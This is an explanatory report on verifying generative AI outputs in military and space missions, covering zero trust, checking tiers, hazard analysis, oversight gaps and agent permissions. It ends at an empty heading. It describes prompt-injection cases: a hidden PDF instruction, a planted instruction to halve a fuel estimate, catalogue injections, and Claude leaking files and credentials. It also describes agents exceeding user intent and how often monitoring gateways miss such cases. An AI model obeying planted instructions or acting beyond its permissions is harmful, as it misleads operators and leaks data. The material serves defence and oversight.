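# Treating generative AI outputs as unverified in defence and space missions: human review, adversarial testing and anomaly detection

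## What treating an AI output as unverified means

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or plans from patterns it learned in training. Armed forces and space agencies now use it to draft reports, propose military plans and write commands for spacecraft. Treating an output as unverified means not filing, sending or acting on it until something other than the model has checked it. The check may use a separate calculation, a database or a simulator, or a person may compare the output with the source documents. The practice is based on, and often named after, zero trust, the computer security principle of trusting no user, device or message by default and checking each request.

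### Zero trust on a network

Organisations used to defend a network at its edge. A firewall kept outsiders out, but anyone who had logged in could reach a broad collection of files and machines, and an intruder who got past the firewall could move from machine to machine with little in the way. Before the name "zero trust" existed, the US Department of Defense was working on an alternative that secured individual transactions. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) credits the name to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. Security engineers commonly cite this document, Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for the definition. It is intended for civilian unclassified systems and does not apply to national security systems unless the responsible federal officials approve.

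Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner regards as compromised. A request from a computer inside headquarters must meet the same requirements as one from public Wi-Fi, and permission to use one resource does not give access to another. Under least privilege, the system grants only the rights to read, write or delete that the task needs. Because the owner assumes an attacker is already inside, they authenticate every connection and encrypt all traffic.

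In Rose and colleagues' model, a policy engine grants or denies each access request based on who is asking, the state of the device, the time and place, and past behaviour. A gateway in front of the resource then opens or closes the connection to match that decision. They compare the space behind the gateway to an airport boarding area, where everyone counts as screened because they passed the same checkpoint. Zero trust moves the checkpoint close to each resource to make that area as small as possible.

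This method controls who can access what. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still get into the employee database, because that account is authorised to use it. A language model on an approved network raises a related problem, since its answers can be false even when its access is authorised.

### What a security clearance leaves open

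The access controls and security accreditation for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models, do not show whether a model's answer is true. According to Joint Base San Antonio, users need a common access card, which is the Defense Department's identity card, and a connection to the department's unclassified network. The portal's models have cleared Impact Level 5, an accreditation that concerns data protection. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that this level covers systems that store and process sensitive but unclassified data.

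Security and accuracy are easy to conflate, as the Department of War, the Defense Department's current name for itself, did in its launch announcement. It described the tools as certified and therefore "secure for operational use", and claimed that connecting Gemini, Google's model, to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". An accreditation process supports the security claim, but the announcement gave no error rate to support the claim about hallucinations. The San Antonio base printed the tool's own list of its abilities, which included auditing computer code for security. That list is also a model output, and the way to check the auditing claim would be to give the model code with known flaws and count how many it finds.

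A large language model, the kind of generative AI that works mainly with text, can be fluent and wrong because of how it writes. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training tunes these probabilities on a very large body of writing, and later training favours answers that people rate highly. No step in generating the text has to check whether a sentence is true. If someone asks for the date of an inspection that appears nowhere in the files, the model may still write a correctly formatted date because a date usually follows such words. Output that reads as fact but is false or has no support in the sources is called a hallucination.

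Retrieval, in which software fetches documents and places them in the model's input, helps because the likely continuation then tends to follow the documents. But a model can misread a document or merge two of them, and the document itself can be wrong. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported, for example, that some service members feared that the stored Google search results GenAI.mil drew on by default would corrupt its answers.

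Low error rates also add up over a long document. If a report makes 40 factual statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%. About one such report in three would contain at least one false statement.

### Where bad output comes from

An AI output can be wrong because of an ordinary error, hostile input, or a model acting outside its instructions. A model that summarises maintenance records for a fleet of army trucks, for example, could fail in any of these ways. Distinguishing these causes is useful because a check that works against one can miss another.

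An honest error is one that nobody tried to cause. Hallucinations, arithmetic mistakes and reliance on an outdated record are all honest errors. For example, a summary might list 41 serviceable trucks when the record lists 14. Anyone who compares the summary with the current record will find the mistake.

The best-known form of hostile input is prompt injection, in which an opponent places text in a model's input, often inside a document, to make the model follow the opponent's instructions. The attack works because the model receives the user's orders and the documents as one stream of tokens, with no dependable barrier between them. For example, a parts supplier could add white text to a PDF, invisible on the page, with an instruction for any AI system that reads it to leave out brake failures. Every sentence in the resulting summary might be true, in which case a reviewer who checked each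 one against the record would pass it. Only someone who looked for missing information would notice the omission. In 2020, before chatbots were in common use, Rose and colleagues warned more generally that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task on the attacker's behalf.

Models that act outside their instructions are mainly a problem with AI agents. An agent is a generative model connected to tools so that it can take actions, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Software around the model scans its text for commands, runs them, feeds the results back and lets the model continue, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An agent told to summarise the open repair orders might also close several that look like duplicates. The database would then be wrong, even if the summary was accurate and nobody had attacked the agent. Denying the agent permission to change the database would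 prevent this, but reading the summary more closely would not.

It is often impossible to tell from the output alone which of these has happened. The missing brake failures could be sabotage or a lapse. This is one argument for refusing outputs by default, since a reviewer can then hold one back before anyone knows what caused the fault.

### How much output there is to check

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its only model. Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) described it as apparently one of the first mass deployments of a commercial generative tool across the whole department. By the start of July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, again gave the figure as 1.7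 million, out of about 3 million personnel, compared with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI before the second Trump administration. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, also reports his estimate that half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day.

A day later the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. A week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. The July figure is safer to quote.

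Most of the work these sources describe is office work. Google Cloud, which sells the underlying service, lists first drafts of acquisition documents, summaries of long files and briefing materials for leaders. BGR lists memos, slides and award packages. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) covers drafts intended for readers outside the department. Staff had also built more than 100,000 custom agents by July, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards adds that the department is trying out agents on parts of its "authority to operate" process, the paperwork by which it approves software for use. Unverified output could therefore end up in approvals that other people rely on.

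Beyond office work, the US Air Force has run experiments that used models to generate courses of action (plans that state which forces do what, and in what order). NASA has also driven its Perseverance rover on Mars along routes that a generative model helped plan. Mazol said the department would also put the newest commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

Officials tend to report the benefit as time saved. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, on an agent that cut one kind of incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Those figures measure speed, not accuracy. Checking the output need not cancel the gain, since a five-minute check would bring the total to six and a half minutes, about a third of the original time.

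Across a whole department, missed errors and false alarms add up. As an illustration, if each of the half million daily users produced one output a day and 1% of outputs contained a serious mistake, there would be 5,000 wrong outputs a day. A check with a detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that it catches) of 80% would stop 4,000 of them and miss 1,000. If its false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags) were 5%, it would also flag 24,750 correct outputs. Staff would then have 28,750 flagged items a day, of which about one in seven would be wrong.

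One easy remedy is to ask another model. Since August the portal has also offered ChatGPT and Grok, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents this as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on much of the same public text can make the same mistake. An independent check does not share the model's data, reasoning or likely mistakes.

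### An extension of the term, and an objection to it

"Zero trust for outputs" extends the security term and is not a settled standard. A contributor to a forum of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body for engineers, argues for this extension in *Zero Trust Was Not Built for Generative AI Pipelines. Should It Be?* and describes NIST's work on the subject as started but unfinished for generative AI. The post is one person's argument and is not supported by an experiment, though its account of the original principle agrees with that of Rose and colleagues.

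On this view, some of the principle transfers easily. Every call to a model can carry a verified identity, and a system that answers personnel questions has no need to search financial plans. Assuming a breach means treating each response as possibly the work of an adversary. Other parts fit badly. Software that inspects network traffic cannot tell a patient's diagnosis from harmless text. An agent may need to read widely but write almost nowhere, which the contributor finds most security frameworks cannot express well. Retrieval adds another problem, because a model can combine three authorised documents into a text that nobody authorised. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave a military example in the MeriTalk report on Army tools. He said a model could infer from maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans which units will be least ready in the next 60 days, although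 no single document contains that assessment.

Applying "zero trust" to AI outputs keeps the principle that each item is approved only after a check. The machinery for checking access requests doesn't carry over, however, so a security engineer might object that the label has been stretched too far. Software can settle an access request at once by checking whether the credential is valid and the policy allows the action. No credential shows that a fuel estimate is correct, and establishing that can take longer than writing the estimate did. The shared label also creates a practical risk, because an office that has bought a "zero trust" network may assume that the phrase covers its chatbot's answers.

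Suppose a supply officer asks a model how much fuel a convoy needs. Because a wrong figure could strand the trucks, her unit already requires a separate calculation and a signature for every estimate. The model can read the vehicle list and the route, but it cannot send an order. Before the unit adopted the model, testers hid an instruction in a route document telling it to halve the fuel figure. The model did so, and the unit changed the set-up. The model now answers the officer's request with 4,600 litres. A spreadsheet that uses numbers directly from the vehicle register multiplies 40 trucks by 350 kilometres by 0.4 litres per kilometre and gets 5,600. The officer checks the register, sees that the model left out some of the trucks, corrects the figure and signs. The unit stores the request, the model's version, the documents the model read and the correction. Over the following month,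 a clerk notices that the model and the spreadsheet differ on 9% of estimates, up from 2%, and the unit stops using the model for fuel until someone finds out why.

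## Deciding how much checking each use needs and who answers for it

Few offices could check every memo as thoroughly as the supply officer's unit checked its fuel estimates, so an organisation has to sort its uses of generative AI before anyone starts checking outputs. One workable way is to ask what happens if the output is wrong, whether anyone can undo the consequences, how much time there is to check, and whether an independent check exists.

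### Sorting uses

The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, already has a scale for rating consequences. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reproduces its four categories. A catastrophic failure kills or permanently disables someone, or costs at least $10 million. A critical failure leaves someone partly disabled, or costs at least $1 million. A marginal failure causes an injury that keeps someone off work, or costs at least $100,000. Anything smaller is negligible.

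The standard then combines severity with probability in a grid, which can mislead an office choosing checks. A negligible failure that happens often gets the same rating, medium, as a catastrophic one so unlikely that planners may assume it will never happen. NASA's scale, which Hobbs and colleagues also reproduce, puts every probability from 0 to 20% in its lowest band, so a model that is wrong 3% of the time would be grouped with one that is wrong 0.03% of the time. Sorting by severity first and dealing with error rates separately works better.

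An action is reversible only if someone would notice a mistake and undo it before it did harm. An office can correct a memo the next morning, but a spacecraft can't recover propellant it has burned. An action that nobody is watching should count as irreversible, even if someone could undo it in principle.

The time available matters because people under pressure skip checks that take too long. If a decision is due in ten minutes, a two-hour check has to happen in advance, for example by limiting the model to options that staff have already tested. Staff can check a fuel figure independently by recomputing it in a spreadsheet from the vehicle register, but they have no independent check for a forecast of how an enemy commander will react. Asking a second model is a poor substitute because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

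The answers can set one of three levels of checking:

- **Light:** the person who asked for the output reads and corrects it, and a colleague samples a few each month.
- **Standard:** a second person traces every factual statement to its source and looks for omissions.
- **Full:** the output must pass an independent calculation or simulation, and a named person must approve it.

A use needs light checking if a mistake would have negligible consequences, standard checking if the consequences would be marginal, and full checking if they would be critical or catastrophic. A use moves up a level if nobody could undo a mistake in time. If the unit has no time for the required check and cannot do it in advance, it should not use the model for that task.

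| Use | Worst likely consequence | Can anyone undo it? | Time to check | Independent check | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on office procedures | Negligible | Yes, with a correction | Hours | The office's own records | Light |
| Intelligence summary | Marginal to critical | Partly, since readers may already have acted | Hours | The original reports | Standard, or full if it supports an attack |
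| Course of action | Catastrophic | Only before the order goes out | Minutes to days | Calculations for fuel, distance and timing, but nothing for the enemy's reaction | Full |
| Spacecraft command | Up to catastrophic | Often not | Usually days | A simulator | Full |

The level of checking should depend on how the output will be used, not on the type of document. A memo that forms part of the Pentagon's software approvals, for example, needs full checking if it could help put an unsafe system into service. An analyst can compare an intelligence summary with the original reports to see whether the model summarised them faithfully, but this does not show whether the reports were true. That comparison may be enough for a weekly digest, but it is not enough for a commander choosing what to strike.

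A course of action is the hardest of the four cases to check. Staff can recompute how long a column of vehicles takes to reach a bridge, but they can't calculate whether the enemy will leave the bridge standing. A planner can check the arithmetic with a calculator and judge the assumptions about the enemy separately, without relying on the model. A spacecraft command may be easier to check, even if a mistake would be more expensive, because engineers know the vehicle's physics and can first try the command on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of that particular craft.

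According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025), the US Space Force is working out which space processes suit AI and which should always have a human on the loop. A human on the loop watches an otherwise autonomous system and can step in.

### How many errors get through

Once a unit knows roughly how often a model is wrong and how often its checks fail, it can estimate how many mistakes will reach the people who act on the output:

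*uncaught errors = outputs × error rate × share the first check misses × share of those the second check also misses*

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 30 are wrong. A check that catches 80% of the errors misses 6. If a second check also catches 80%, and its misses are unrelated to the first one's, 1.2 errors remain on average. If both checks miss exactly the same cases, all 6 remain. Most pairs of checks probably fall in between. For example, if the second check missed half of what the first one missed, 3 errors would remain.

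The result is an average. With 30 errors and a 4% chance that each slips past both checks, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96^30, or about 71%. An office writing memos could accept that risk, but a unit sending engine commands would need a better check, fewer outputs or a model that makes fewer mistakes.

The formula can also show how much checking is needed to meet a chosen error limit. If the unit can tolerate an average of one uncaught error per 1,000 outputs, its checks together may miss no more than 1 in 30 errors, or 3.3%. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors together miss 4%, which is slightly too many. A third such check would lower the average to 0.24 uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs, but each added check also delays correct outputs. If each check wrongly flags 5% of the 970 correct outputs, and their false alarms are also independent, two checks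 hold up about 95 of them and three about 138.

These numbers are only as accurate as the rates they are calculated from, which a unit has to measure for its own tasks. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, so it makes sense to apply it separately to each level of consequence. It starts with the outputs, so it cannot account for a failure that began earlier, such as a problem that nobody reported to the model.

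### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is a way to find those earlier failures. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in a 2018 handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, a team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, either a person or software, gives instructions to a process and receives feedback from it. The team asks how each instruction could cause harm if it is missing, wrong for the situation, too early, too late, or lasts too long. For each answer, it writes a short scenario and looks for a way to prevent it.

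Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, applied this to a language-processing system at their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes. Managers there write weekly reports. One language model, XLNet, picks out paragraphs with a negative tone and treats them as risks. Another model compares the risks across customers, and any that are at least 65% similar go to a person as a possible problem for several customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. The system only sorts text, but an office that uses a chatbot to summarise reports could have many of the same problems.

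The first hazard on Crombie and Byrne's list was that managers might not write down bad news, in which case the company would miss the risk even if both models worked perfectly. In the control loop for this hazard, the chief engineer's office gives managers guidance and training, then uses the number and source of the negative items they report to judge whether they are following it. In another loop, for false alarms, the model's developer sets a required rate before tuning starts, compares it with the rate achieved, and adjusts the model.

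Crombie and Byrne drew 13 such loops and proposed more than 100 mitigations. They counted 69 scenarios that began with an unsafe instruction and 86 with other causes, such as a sound instruction that nobody carried out. Their breakdown of the 69 adds up to 83, so either some scenarios fall into two groups or the count is wrong. In one table they also try to limit false negatives by setting a requirement on the true negative rate, but this requires the true positive rate, which is the share of real risks that the system finds.

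Most of the mitigation themes concern the organisation around the models: staffing, peer review, reporting rules, cybersecurity tests and clear requirements. The measures specific to AI included choosing suitable training data and monitoring the model's inputs. Crombie and Byrne concluded that STPA was useful, but they did not measure whether the mitigations reduced the number of missed risks, or whether a simpler review would have found most of them. Someone must also decide which of the 100 measures to pay for first, and could start by sorting the scenarios by consequence and reversibility.

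Their second case was a conceptual system that uses a neural network to find faint objects in infrared images from space. They focused on technical faults in the design and found the method effective while engineers could still change the architecture. This is a good reason to do a hazard analysis before a unit buys a model or connects it to anything.

### The Trusted AI Framework

Crombie and Byrne presented STPA as a way to carry out parts of the Trusted AI Framework, a broader method that The Aerospace Corporation had already built. In *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments*, Slingerland and Perry (2021) say that the trust a system needs depends on how critical its task is to the mission, how complex the algorithm is and how much the system may do on its own. They draw these as the three sides of a "risk cube". Autonomy is a useful addition to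 the questions above, because an agent that can edit a flight plan needs more checking than a chatbot that can only suggest the edit, even if both use the same model.

The framework divides the work into three "threads". Engineers first define the task and the data precisely. Slingerland and Perry give the example of a satellite whose objective is to collect as many images as possible. It neglects targets far from where it is already pointing because the objective doesn't include each image's priority. Engineers then decide what would count as evidence of trustworthiness and test for it. They might check that similar inputs give similar answers, that the system's confidence matches its accuracy, and that users can predict what it will do. Once the system is in use, they monitor it and keep a way to interrupt it.

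*Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework* (Mandrake, Doran and colleagues, 2022) describes how the corporation tried the framework on two projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). MAARS is a suite of algorithms meant to run on board a rover and make it safer and more productive. OWLS combines instruments and software to look for life on an icy moon and choose which data to send to Earth. Both would operate with little human control. A mistake by OWLS could be hard to notice, since scientists might never see the data it ranked too low to transmit.

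For *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* (2022), Amini, Ono and colleagues asked JPL staff who develop autonomous systems what they would need in order to trust one. They then revised the framework for space missions and added a way to estimate the required trust from the mission's criticality and main stakeholders. This is evidence that engineers can fit the framework to real projects. There is little evidence here of how many errors the framework prevents, which would take a comparison with projects that did not use it. The Aerospace Corporation still lists the framework as part of its strategy in a 2026 brochure, *Harnessing the Power of AI*, but gives no results there.

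### Readiness levels

Even when a use is in the right tier, the system may not be ready for it. In the 1970s NASA began grading the maturity of hardware with Technology Readiness Levels, which now run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for equipment that has flown successfully. Hobbs and colleagues, in a joint group from the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, adapted these levels for autonomous software. Their Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels use one scale of 1 to 9 for the system's demonstrated abilities and another for how much good reason people have to trust it.

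The example given for the readiness scale is a hypothetical neural network that docks one satellite with another. At level 1, a company has the idea and has thought about some of the risks. At level 4, the network controls a detailed digital twin while operators watch and say what telemetry they want. By level 6, it runs on the actual hardware with normal and abnormal inputs. At level 7, it flies, but the real satellite practises docking with a simulated one, so the two cannot collide. Level 9 requires successful operation on several programmes and continued monitoring for odd behaviour.

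The trust scale covers the designer's trust first, then the tester's, then the operator's. At level 3 a tester finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and at level 5 an operator does so in a simulator. At level 9 the whole community of operators must accept the system, including in conditions known to cause errors. Hobbs and colleagues call high trust in an unready system overconfidence, and low trust in a ready one underconfidence. GenAI.mil's popularity shows that people are willing to try it, but that would not be enough to place it on either scale.

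These levels work better as a checklist than as a measurement. They don't define "acceptable" with a number, and Hobbs and colleagues expected to refine the trust criteria with further research. The description of the software at level 7 repeats "early prototypes" from level 3, which looks like a copying error because level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards.

The levels also depend on the system staying the same. Hobbs and colleagues explain that NASA engineers qualify a design once, as long as it does not change. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory began work in 2016 on a planner that lets the Perseverance rover adjust its own schedule, started the test campaign in October 2021 and put the planner into operation on 5 October 2023 (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2025). Suppliers replace commercial language models in much less time. A unit would have to treat each new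 version as a changed design and repeat at least its most important tests, or else rely on results from a different model.

A safer way to gain experience with a system is to let it choose an action but stop it before it acts. Hobbs and colleagues describe how operators did this with AEGIS, software that selects scientific targets for Mars rovers. They allowed it to carry out more and more of the planning steps before they let it make an observation by itself. A headquarters could similarly spend a few months comparing a model's draft courses of action with the staff's own plans. This works only where there is time to spare, and the staff still have to do the work the model was meant to save them.

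### Who answers for the checks

Setting a level of checking does little good unless someone is responsible for applying it. Hobbs and colleagues cite research on aerospace automation that found operators answer for the mission, engineers for the design, and managers for the larger goals and the budget. Each group can reasonably believe that someone else is checking the output.

A unit can avoid this by writing down a name for each duty before the system goes into use. One person owns the use and decides its level. Another, who does not report to the owner, measures the error rate and the detection rates. Whoever approves an output answers for it, provided they had the time and documents to check it. The supply officer, for example, could answer for the fuel figure she signed, but not for a hidden instruction that the testers missed.

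The unit must also name who may stop the system. Anyone who operates it should be able to stop it at once without permission, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a delayed one. The owner should decide whether to restart it, after someone has found the cause. Slingerland and Perry add that the stop must be designed so that it does not disrupt other systems that depend on the AI. A planning office needs a way to produce plans by hand, and a spacecraft needs a safe state to return to.

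Where a person cannot react in time, software has to stop the system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor on NASA's Curiosity rover that checks the vehicle's state eight times a second during a drive and halts it if, for example, it tilts too far. The operators on Earth still answer for that stop because they set the limits.

Responsibility is more spread out at the top of the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the arrangement in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) oversees policy, while the military services and defence agencies carry it out and find the staff. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, but the office now sits one level lower, under the undersecretary for research and engineering.

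### What the rules require

The Pentagon's approach, which it calls Responsible AI, rests on ethical principles from 2020 and a 2021 memorandum with six tenets on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, points out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. This makes them weaker than they may sound. She said the department had signalled that its staff should implement them.

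Directive 3000.09 sets a firmer rule for weapons. The 2012 text, as quoted by Slingerland and Perry, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot complete an engagement as they intended must end it or seek further human input. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment. The directive binds the armed services, but it covers autonomy in weapon systems, so a chatbot that drafts a course of action falls outside it unless the chatbot is part of a weapon.

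In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy that puts speed first. Under the strategy, according to GAO, Responsible AI means using models without supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and "objectivity" is a main criterion for buying models. The strategy also calls for metrics on how new AI capabilities affect the mission. These could include error and detection rates, but a unit could also meet that requirement by counting hours saved.

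Civilian agencies have a more explicit procedure. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, they must identify "high-impact" uses and complete an impact assessment before deploying one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that an agency's chief AI officer may waive particular requirements only on the basis of a written risk assessment, and must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days. The criteria for high impact include effects on privacy and access to benefits, among other things, so an agency still needs its own way to rank a spacecraft command. The Defense Department is exempt from some of the related duties to publish an inventory of its AI uses. NASA files an inventory, and was the only one of the 11 agencies GAO reviewed to report no generative AI uses for 2024.

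NASA's binding rules for software engineering, NPR 7150.2D, also sort software into classes, from A for spacecraft that carry people to F for ordinary business computing. Software in the higher classes must meet more requirements. This is a tier system like the one above, and it would apply to AI-written flight code as to any other. The British Ministry of Defence went further in November 2024 by publishing rules specific to AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Its first part is a directive that requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

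### Whether the Pentagon is following its own plan

The Pentagon set out 64 lines of effort in 2022 to put its principles into practice. As of April 2026, 29 were incomplete, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February. Over roughly the same period, the department counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division.

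The Pentagon's Responsible AI Council, where the services discuss such problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that during the gap, four parts of the department had difficulties that the council could have eased. One recurring problem was that offices interpreted the guidance differently. GAO recommended giving the council a charter that sets its duties and meeting schedule, and acting on the vacancies.

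GAO also surveyed officials about 10 military AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps towards the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations. This may be a good sign, because a team that has identified no risks may not have looked for them. The 10 selected projects cannot represent all 378, and some were at an early stage.

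The department agreed with both recommendations. KJZZ reports that it had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published them. The staffing problem looks harder to fix, because GAO found that the department was unlikely to fill the vacancies. According to an earlier GAO report, a national commission had already named the department's lack of AI talent as a major obstacle in 2021.

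Hegseth accepts less oversight for the sake of speed. In a January speech at SpaceX, he called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable, and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Slow review is a disadvantage if an opponent fields a useful system first. But the department argued in its 2022 plan that Responsible AI would speed adoption, because people take up tools they have reason to trust, and GAO makes the same case. Tiers partly resolve the dispute, since they let most office work through quickly and reserve the slow checks for uses that could kill someone or lose a spacecraft.

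Slow checks still need staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes in one fast-track route for new weapons. Not all of those programmes involve AI, but the office is one of the few bodies that can check a weapon without answering to the service that wants to buy it.

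Buyers can also require checks in contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Defense Department and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. Those lessons could include contract terms on testing. Without shared lessons, each buyer must decide alone whether to demand an error rate from the supplier, and for which tasks.

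## Limiting what the AI system can read and do

The buyer decides what the AI system can access once it is running. This decision matters most for agents, because they can act before anyone has read their output. The usual remedy is to have the model propose an action and a person or separate software carry it out.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, recommends this separation and credits it to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP calls it "excessive agency" when a system has enough functions, permissions or autonomy to do damage.

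### One request from start to finish

Suppose a maintenance sergeant asks an agent to order brake pads for a platoon's 12 trucks. Each truck takes two sets, so the platoon can never need more than 24. The request goes through seven steps:

1. The agent logs in under its own identity, not the sergeant's, with a token (a temporary digital pass) that expires after 15 minutes.
2. The system stores the sergeant's task as a set of limits: brake pads only, for these 12 trucks, no more than 24 sets, delivered to the unit's own depot.
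3. Within those limits, the agent can read the 12 maintenance records and the parts catalogue, but no personnel files or other units' records.
4. The model finds eight trucks with worn pads and writes a request to the ordering tool for 16 sets. It doesn't hold the password for the ordering system, so this text has no effect by itself.
5. A gateway, which is a program between the agent and its tools, compares the request with the limits. It can allow the request, refuse it or pass it to a person.
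6. If the gateway allows the order, it places it with its own credentials and returns a confirmation number to the agent.
7. The gateway records the request, the decision and the result in a log that the agent cannot edit.

The gateway blocks the order if a hidden instruction in the catalogue makes the model request 160 sets, but allows it if the instruction leads to a request for 24, because it checks only whether the agent may order that many, not whether the trucks need them. Someone would have to compare the order with the maintenance records to find the eight surplus sets.

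### Why a valid login is not enough

Access control alone would not stop even the larger order if the agent used the sergeant's account. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this problem the "hijacked authorized agent". They study high-performance computing, in which many researchers share a large cluster. An agent there usually runs with its user's full rights, so a researcher who works on three projects gives the agent access to all three. If a planted instruction in one project's data misleads the agent, its login and file permissions are still valid. It can then leak data through its encrypted connection to the language model, which the cluster has to allow for the agent to work.

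Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem with an office product. According to its *How we contain Claude across products*, an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude send a user's other files to an attacker's account. The network filter let them through because the account was on Anthropic's own servers, an approved destination. Anthropic now also checks that each such request belongs to the user's session. It advises assuming that approving an address gives access to every function available there.

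Misleading instructions can also come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Software that checked for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would have prevented the leak.

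### Permissions, labels and gateways

ISACA advises organisations to list every identity that their AI systems use, prefer short-lived tokens and remove any standing access that nobody can justify. In Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, a walled-off simulated computer where the agent's code runs. The agent gets a token that lasts for one session and can be cancelled without locking out the user. The user's folders can be read-only, open to changes, or open to changes but not deletions. Even with the last setting, the agent can destroy a record by overwriting it.

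Software can also label outside documents as untrusted data, for example by putting markers around a supplier's PDF and telling the model not to follow instructions between them. This helps the model distinguish its sources but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore a planted instruction. Even with Anthropic's defences, attackers who adapted over 100 attempts succeeded about 5–6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark. The label also has to stay with the content, so if one agent summarises an untrusted document for another, the second should treat the summary as untrusted too.

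A gateway can apply fixed rules, such as the limit of 24 sets, or use another model to judge each request. Fixed rules are predictable but cover only what their author anticipated. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a model-based gateway in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. A quick filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower check reasons about the flagged requests. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not its explanations, so those explanations cannot influence approval.

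Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests from Anthropic staff. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The last figure is the most relevant to everyday use but the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gateway detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls a person. Anthropic says the gateway should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

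A separate network limits the damage if a gateway makes a mistake. The brake-pad agent, for example, needs access to the maintenance records and the ordering system, but not the internet. The unit can then reserve human approval for actions that nobody could reverse in time. The approver should see the exact order that the gateway will send, because the agent's summary could be wrong.

### Attestation on a shared computer

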